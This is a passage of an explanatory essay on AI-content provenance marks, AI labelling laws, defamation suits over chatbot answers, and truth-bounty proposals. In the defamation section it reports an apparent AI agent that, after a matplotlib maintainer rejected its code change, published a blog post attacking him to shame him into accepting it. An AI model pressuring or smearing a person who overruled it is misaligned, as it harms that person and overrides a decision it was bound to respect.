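Some failures came from companies recording the same fact in different places. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator put its AI notice in an older metadata field. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field. Pinterest read OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, although both companies use the C2PA standard. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

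These tests were easy in one respect, because Indicator used generators from companies that had promised to mark their output, and a deceiver can choose a generator that doesn't. If only half of the deceptive images on Instagram came from companies that had made this promise (a hypothetical figure), labelling 14 percent of that half would mean labelling 7 percent of all deceptive images there. In the earlier experiment with imitation Instagram posts, labelling fewer than about 11 to 17 percent of fakes risked making people believe the fakes more on average.

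Both audits predate the European rules that took effect in August 2026, and platforms have promised more since the audits. TikTok announced on 10 July that it was joining the C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Membership alone is little proof that a company labels its AI content, because Meta was already on the committee when Indicator found that Meta's generator was not adding Content Credentials.

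### What the law required by December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains its two main duties for AI-made media. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. Businesses and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must label it as AI-made in a way viewers can notice without special tools. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output.

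The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities handle most enforcement.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign it can show that they comply by following its measures, while others have to show it another way. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that accepted the section on marking AI output.

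The law has already changed what companies do with text. OpenAI had dropped a plan to watermark text by September 2024, after almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less. A company that marked its text alone risked losing those users to a rival, but a legal duty on all providers greatly reduces that risk. OpenAI now has its own text watermark, textGrain, which supports compliance with the European rule.

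Article 50 of the EU AI Act treats paid speech more strictly than unpaid speech. An influencer who regularly earns money from posts counts as a professional and has to label a deepfake, while somebody who makes the same video as a hobby does not. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or a responsible editor controls it. A fake research institute might claim this exemption by naming an editor, although the Commission doesn't accept a spelling check as review.

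The article doesn't require a platform to display marks just because it hosts the media. California, China and India have gone further.

| Place | Duty on AI services | Duty on platforms | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mark output for software to detect | None for hosting alone | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems |
| California | Mark output and offer a free detector | Keep provenance data and make it easy to see | 2 August 2026 for AI services; 1 January 2027 for platforms |
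| China | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Check the metadata and label posts | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Label synthetic media and add metadata | Ask uploaders to declare it, check, and label it | 20 February 2026 |

California's dates come from an October 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act, which covers large platforms and AI generators with more than a million monthly users. If platforms comply, the amendment should end the kind of stripping of provenance data that The Washington Post found. It also requires cameras and phones to record provenance by default if they are first produced for sale in the state in 2028 or later.

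China's rules for platforms include labels for cases where the evidence of AI use is incomplete. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated content if it detects other traces of AI. This reflects the uncertainty better than treating every unmarked picture as real, but it relies on detection software that makes mistakes.

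These laws affect a covert operation such as Storm-1516 mainly by requiring its software suppliers to add marks, and the operation can look for a supplier that the laws don't cover.

### A valid signature on a false claim

According to C2PA's explainer, provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". For example, in the experiment with the fictional official John Carter, the researchers filmed an actor confessing to a bribe before they made the deepfake. A phone could have signed that film with a valid credential, because the camera really did record a man in a bar, but the credential would not show whether anyone took a bribe.

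Credentials are somewhat better at exposing old footage. If someone presents a photograph of a 2019 flood as today's news, an intact record would reveal the date. But the false caption is usually outside the signed file, so a reader has to notice the conflict. Selective editing is even harder to expose. A record might show that an advertiser trimmed a clip of James Talarico, but not that the missing words were "and a lock on the door".

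Credentials do even less for written posts. Software can sign a document, but the signature is lost when somebody copies a paragraph into a post. Credentials also don't normally show who paid for the speech, so an influencer could post an authentic photograph with a valid credential and still hide the fee.

Sources that already have a reputation to protect benefit most. In the terms of the first section, a newspaper that signs its pictures raises p, the chance that people will trace a false one back to it. If its L is large, it then has a strong reason to check the pictures first. A signed original also makes it harder for a politician to dismiss a real recording as fake.

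Public bodies have begun to use credentials in this way. In October 2026, the UK government announced a trial on some of its own material (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). In a Japanese article about AI disinformation in Ukraine, Kodera (2026) writes that people first expected the technology to expose fakes, but as fakes become indistinguishable from real footage, broadcasters need it to prove that their own footage is real.

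Content Credentials are less helpful to an honest witness who has to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to journalists anonymously. She hasn't used AI, but her production software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name, email address and country when she installed it. The record it adds for transparency could therefore reveal who she is.

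The standard doesn't require personal details. In one C2PA example, a human rights organisation receives a video of police violence and removes information about the person who filmed it. The verified record then makes a court more likely to admit the video as evidence. Removing the information protects the witness if the organisation does it properly, but viewers then have to trust the organisation's account of where the video came from, much as newspaper readers have to trust a reporter's account of an unnamed source.

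### If cameras signed everything by default

Supporters of the standard can reply that it is weak now because it isn't widely used. A missing record means little while most genuine photos and videos lack one. If nearly every phone signed its photos and videos and platforms kept the records, a shocking video without one would look suspicious, and its makers could not avoid that by using an AI generator that doesn't mark its output.

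A calculation shows how much would change. Let a be the share of genuine pictures that reach viewers with a camera's record intact. Suppose that 10 percent of the shocking pictures in circulation are fake and that no fake carries such a record. The chance that a picture without a record is fake is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − a))

| Genuine pictures with an intact record (a) | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
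|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

A missing record is strong evidence that a picture is fake only when adoption is almost complete. Platforms must also preserve the records that phones create. If 90 percent of genuine pictures had a record but platforms preserved only a third of those records, 30 percent of genuine pictures would reach viewers with one, and the chance that a picture without a record was fake would be just 14 percent.

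Web encryption offers a precedent for signing all media. In 2018, when encrypted connections had become common, Google's Chrome browser began to mark all unencrypted sites as "not secure", and visitors came to expect encryption. Fraudsters responded by getting certificates for their own sites, so a secure connection doesn't show that a site is honest. Universal signing would probably have a similar result. It would make some crude fakes easier to doubt, but ambitious deceivers would put more effort into staging scenes or finding faulty devices.

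It would also shift suspicion onto people who have genuine pictures but no record, perhaps because their phone is old or they removed the data for their own safety. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, described to The Washington Post a "potential dystopia" where people mistrust all media until someone authenticates it. C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system, but in its explainer it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

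In the table's 99 percent case, about one in 12 pictures without a record would still be genuine, and some of those could be the only evidence of a crime. A newspaper could investigate such a picture and sign it for the witness, but that would take the same phone calls and staff time as checking a picture does today.

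## Defamation suits and money staked on the truth of a claim

Signatures and verified accounts can help people trace a false claim to its source, but the source may lose nothing unless somebody imposes a penalty. Defamation law lets the target of a false claim sue for damages. Several scholars have also proposed that speakers voluntarily deposit money, which they would lose if somebody proved them wrong.

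### What the target has to prove

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what a person suing for defamation in the United States must show. The speaker must have communicated the claim to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication. The claim must be a false statement of fact about the person suing, so insults and opinions don't count. The speaker must have been at fault, and the claim must have harmed the person's reputation.

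For a private individual, fault usually means negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the claim was false or showed "reckless disregard of whether it was false or not". Despite its name, this standard does not require spite.

The Supreme Court set that standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about paid speech. In 1960, supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. had bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* for about $4,800. The advertisement misstated some details of police action in Montgomery, Alabama, including how many times the police had arrested King. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000, about a hundred times the price of the advertisement. The Supreme Court overturned the award, partly because newspapers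 facing such risks might refuse advertisements from people who had no other way to publish.

### Speakers a lawsuit can't reach

The expected price of a defamatory claim is roughly

a × w × m

Here a is the chance that the target can identify the speaker and bring a case, w is the chance of winning it, and m is the amount the target can collect, which can't exceed the value of the speaker's assets that the court can reach. The figures below are invented and assume damages of $500,000.

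| Speaker | a | w | Assets within reach | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1 | 0.3 | $20 million | $150,000 |
| Influencer with small savings | 1 | 0.3 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Anonymous account run from abroad | 0.02 | 0.9 | $0 | $0 |

The anonymous liar has the weakest defence and pays nothing. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, only the newspaper is worth suing for the money.

American courts can order a platform to identify an anonymous user, but they usually require evidence first, which protects honest critics. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court protected the identity of an online critic of a town councilman because the councilman had not shown a strong enough case. An order in the case of the fake accusation against James Talarico might have revealed little more than a rented phone number.

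### An embezzlement that never happened

AI companies are easy to find and have plenty of money, so people have sued them over false answers that perhaps nobody intended. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The answer described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

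Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, explains that she gave three separate reasons, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors. Riehl also had the real complaint. He doubted the answer from the start and confirmed within about 90 minutes that it was false.
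2. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. He was also a public figure for this purpose, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors counted against actual malice.
3. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

The facts were unusually good for OpenAI, because one sceptical expert read the answer and nobody acted on it. The decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

### Answers that other people may have believed

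Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over chatbot answers that falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He alleged he had repeatedly told Meta about the error. They settled in August, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the false answers cost Meta.

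That October, Starbuck sued Google over 22 answers that its AI tools had allegedly produced since August, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal conviction he never had. Google doesn't argue that any of them were true. The judge refused to dismiss the case in an opinion of 24 July (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

Starbuck's complaints to Google could be important evidence of fault. Courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a newspaper that learns of an error after printing it did not knowingly publish a falsehood. But a chatbot produces a new answer each time somebody asks, so a complaint about one answer can come before the next is published. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the earliest answer in the suit dates from 14 August. However, the court had not seen the letters, so it didn't know which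 falsehoods they identified.

Other parts of his case look weaker. Google's AI itself supplied his figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements and his allegation that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. A language model doesn't normally have access to such records and could have invented both. Adams let the allegations stand because a Delaware plaintiff needs only a "reasonably conceivable" case at this stage. In a Hoover Institution discussion, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer describe the state's rules as unusually permissive. The ruling lets Starbuck seek Google's internal evidence but doesn't decide whether Google defamed him.

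Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case that it lost money. Google's AI Overview allegedly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had backed out after searching on Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

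The company alleges documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars but wants between $110 million and $210 million. Those cancellations amount to less than 1 percent of the lower figure, so most of the claim must rest on other kinds of harm. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. The judge didn't address whether Google was liable, and there was no widely reported ruling on liability by late 2026.

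A Munich court went further on 28 May 2026 by holding Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this because the overview made sense on its own and gave no sign of being unreliable, Richard Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

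The Georgia and Munich courts therefore disagreed about how much a warning should protect a company, although the facts of the two cases also differed. If a warning in small print were always a defence, a company could escape most liability by adding one sentence. The deepfake experiments give reason to doubt that defence, because many viewers kept relying on a video after a much more prominent warning.

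American companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability. Volokh and Bambauer think it doesn't cover text that a company's own AI composes, but Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) reports that most AI defamation cases had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, which leaves few precedents.

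### People who use AI to lie

Unlike a company whose chatbot makes a mistake, someone who asks a model to invent an accusation and then publishes it knows the claim is false, so even a public figure could prove actual malice. A record of the person's instructions to the model may survive, which would make the proof easier. Quinn Emanuel adds that users who carelessly repeat a chatbot's falsehood may be liable too. In both cases, the victim first has to find the user.

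An episode in February 2026 showed how hard that can be. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, rejected a small code change from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him as prejudiced, as Willison (2026) described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's owner was unknown and that the agent had acted by itself to shame him into accepting the code.

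A reader of *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) objected that nobody could know whether the owner had ordered the attack without seeing the agent's instructions. This would matter in court, because an owner who ordered the attack would be responsible for it in the ordinary way, while one who merely left the agent running might at most have been negligent. Much of the agent's post may also have been opinion, which would defeat a defamation claim in either case.

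The account had no reputation or money to lose, though its operator did. Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up post that the operator had later come forward. Until then, Shambaugh had no obvious person to hold responsible. He also complained that coverage by the technology site Ars Technica contained invented quotations, but a known publication can at least receive a complaint and correct its article.

### True stories that publishers drop

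Making defamation easier to prove would deter some lies, but it would also discourage accurate reporting. Suppose an editor is 95 percent sure that a story accusing a businessman of corruption is true. The story would earn $5,000, and an error would cost $1 million. The expected cost of an error is $50,000, so the editor drops the story, even though 19 out of 20 such stories would be true. The editor's calculation doesn't include the public's loss of that information.

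The actual malice rule reduces this risk for stories about public figures, because an honest mistake doesn't lead to damages. The publisher may still have to pay lawyers to prove that the mistake was honest, so a rich person can frighten a small outlet with a weak case. Many US states let judges throw out such cases early. Google wanted a stricter test for Starbuck's complaint for a similar reason, citing rulings about protecting free speech from weak suits. Adams found no Delaware precedent for a higher bar, and the low bar that helped Starbuck would also help a rich plaintiff suing a small publisher.

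AI companies could respond to greater liability by blocking answers about named people's misconduct. That would prevent some invented convictions but would also hide real ones.

### A deposit, a challenger and an arbitrator

In *Truth Bounties* (2024), law professors Arbel and Gilbert propose letting speakers choose their own liability. A speaker pledges money behind a claim, and anyone who proves to private arbitrators that the claim is false can collect the money. Readers can see whether a claim has a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it and who won.

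The idea has a Victorian precedent. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the product, caught influenza and won the £100, but only after suing the company.

Suppose a local news site reports that the city paid $2 million to a company owned by the mayor's brother. The site deposits $10,000 for a year. A reader has records showing that somebody else owns the company, so she pays a $500 fee and sends the records to an arbitrator, a retired judge. If he finds the story false, she gets the $10,000 and her fee back. If he finds it true, she loses the fee, and the site gets its deposit back when the year ends.

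The fee is meant to discourage baseless challenges. Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, quote Arbel and Gilbert's suggestion that it be a single-digit percentage of the bounty. But a challenger who risks a $500 fee to win $10,000 breaks even with a one-in-21 chance of success, ignoring the cost of gathering evidence. A $2,000 fee would raise the break-even chance to one in six but keep out many honest challengers. Neither fee would pay for much of a retired judge's time.

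A deposit gives a new speaker something to lose without years spent building a reputation. In the first section's example, the owner of a disposable account made a profit of 895 from a lie, with a 0.3 chance of exposure. A deposit of 3,000 would create an expected loss of 900 and make the lie unprofitable. The bounty also pays people to look for errors. If that raised the chance of exposure to 0.6, a deposit of 1,500 would be enough.

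But a liar can decline to make a deposit, so the scheme works only if readers distrust claims without one, or if platforms show more people the claims that have one.

Marshall Van Alstyne, a Boston University professor, has a related proposal called truth warrants. Speakers again place money in escrow, where a third party holds it until any dispute is over. Nichols (2025) tests the idea in a dissertation, *Truth warrants*, and suggests making the deposit proportional to a claim's audience, so that a celebrity would risk more than somebody writing to 50 friends. Randomly chosen users could replace the retired judge.

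### Experiments with ten-cent stakes

Nichols ran three experiments with 5,277 people. In the first, 1,490 social media users decided whether to share 20 headlines. They earned five cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost five for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true, much as platforms reward attention. Some could also endorse a headline as true, either for free or by betting on it. If they bet, they gained ten cents if the headline was true and lost ten if it was false.

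| Choices available | True headlines shared for each false one |
|---|---|
| Share or don't share | 0.78 |
| Also endorse for free | 1.00 |
| Also endorse with a stake | 1.64 |

The group with stakes shared true headlines 24 percentage points more often than the group that couldn't endorse, and false ones 8 points less often. Free endorsement had no clear effect on false headlines. People with stakes could have earned money by sharing interesting falsehoods without endorsing them, but they did so less often than people whose endorsements were free.

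The third experiment added a group that received no payment for interesting headlines. The group with stakes shared false headlines about 16 percentage points more often than this unpaid group, so stakes offset only part of the effect of rewarding people for attracting attention.

Enforcement was also perfect in the experiments, because the researchers already knew which headlines were false and applied every penalty automatically. A real scheme needs challengers and arbitrators. The researchers also paid people for endorsing true headlines, while a truth bounty only returns the speaker's own money.

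In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated headlines for accuracy from 1 to 7. A staked endorsement raised the average rating of false headlines by 0.29 points, almost as much as the 0.36 points it added for true ones.

### Buying credibility

A rich liar could exploit that trust by treating the deposit as an advertising expense. The nearly $10 million that Russia spent on Tenet Media would cover almost 1,000 deposits of $10,000. A campaign could also stake money on a false accusation two weeks before an election and forfeit the money only after the vote. Requiring larger deposits for larger audiences would make this more expensive, but a government could still afford them.

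Honest speakers with little money face the opposite problem. If the local news site published 20 stories a day and staked $10,000 on each for a year, it would have $73 million tied up. If it staked money on only a few important stories, readers might doubt the rest. In *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*, Harper and Bambauer (2026) expect struggling newsrooms to resist taking on another financial risk.

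Thinkers50's *The Price of Lies* sets out Van Alstyne's version for political advertisements. Under it, candidates without much money could have a fact-checker approve a message in advance, and investors would then put up the deposit. This should work for claims that a fact-checker can confirm from public records.

Many claims are harder to judge. Harper and Bambauer point out that total cancer deaths are rising but age-adjusted deaths are not, so an arbitrator could defend either verdict on a claim that cancer deaths are rising. News stories also change as reporters learn more, so it is unclear which version the deposit covers. An earlier proposal, Overcoming Bias' *News Accuracy Bonds*, concentrates on claims that someone could prove wrong to an expert and neutral judge. That would cover the invented lawsuit against Wolf River but might not cover the advertisement that used only half of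 Talarico's remark about the border, since he did say those words.

People also have to accept the arbitrator. Retired judges are expensive, and partisans may dismiss experts as part of the elite. Randomly chosen users might seem fairer, but they can't summon witnesses or demand bank records. If the only proof that a claim is false is in a company's private files, the claim could survive every challenge and look more reliable as a result.

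Some audiences may not care who wins. A 2016 Econlib post argued that if such prizes were common, a vicious accusation without one would discredit the accuser. A reader replied that people enjoy malicious lies as a way to show which side they are on, and would ignore the prizes.

Arbel and Gilbert set up a nonprofit called Pledged to try their idea, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. Cicero, an engineering student at the same university, built a prototype website, according to *Truth Bounties*. A prototype can show that the software works, but not whether readers would come to expect deposits. If they did, an employee who reported fraud based on one confidential document would be at a disadvantage. She might be unable to show the document to an investor or arbitrator without revealing her identity, so she would have to publish without a deposit.
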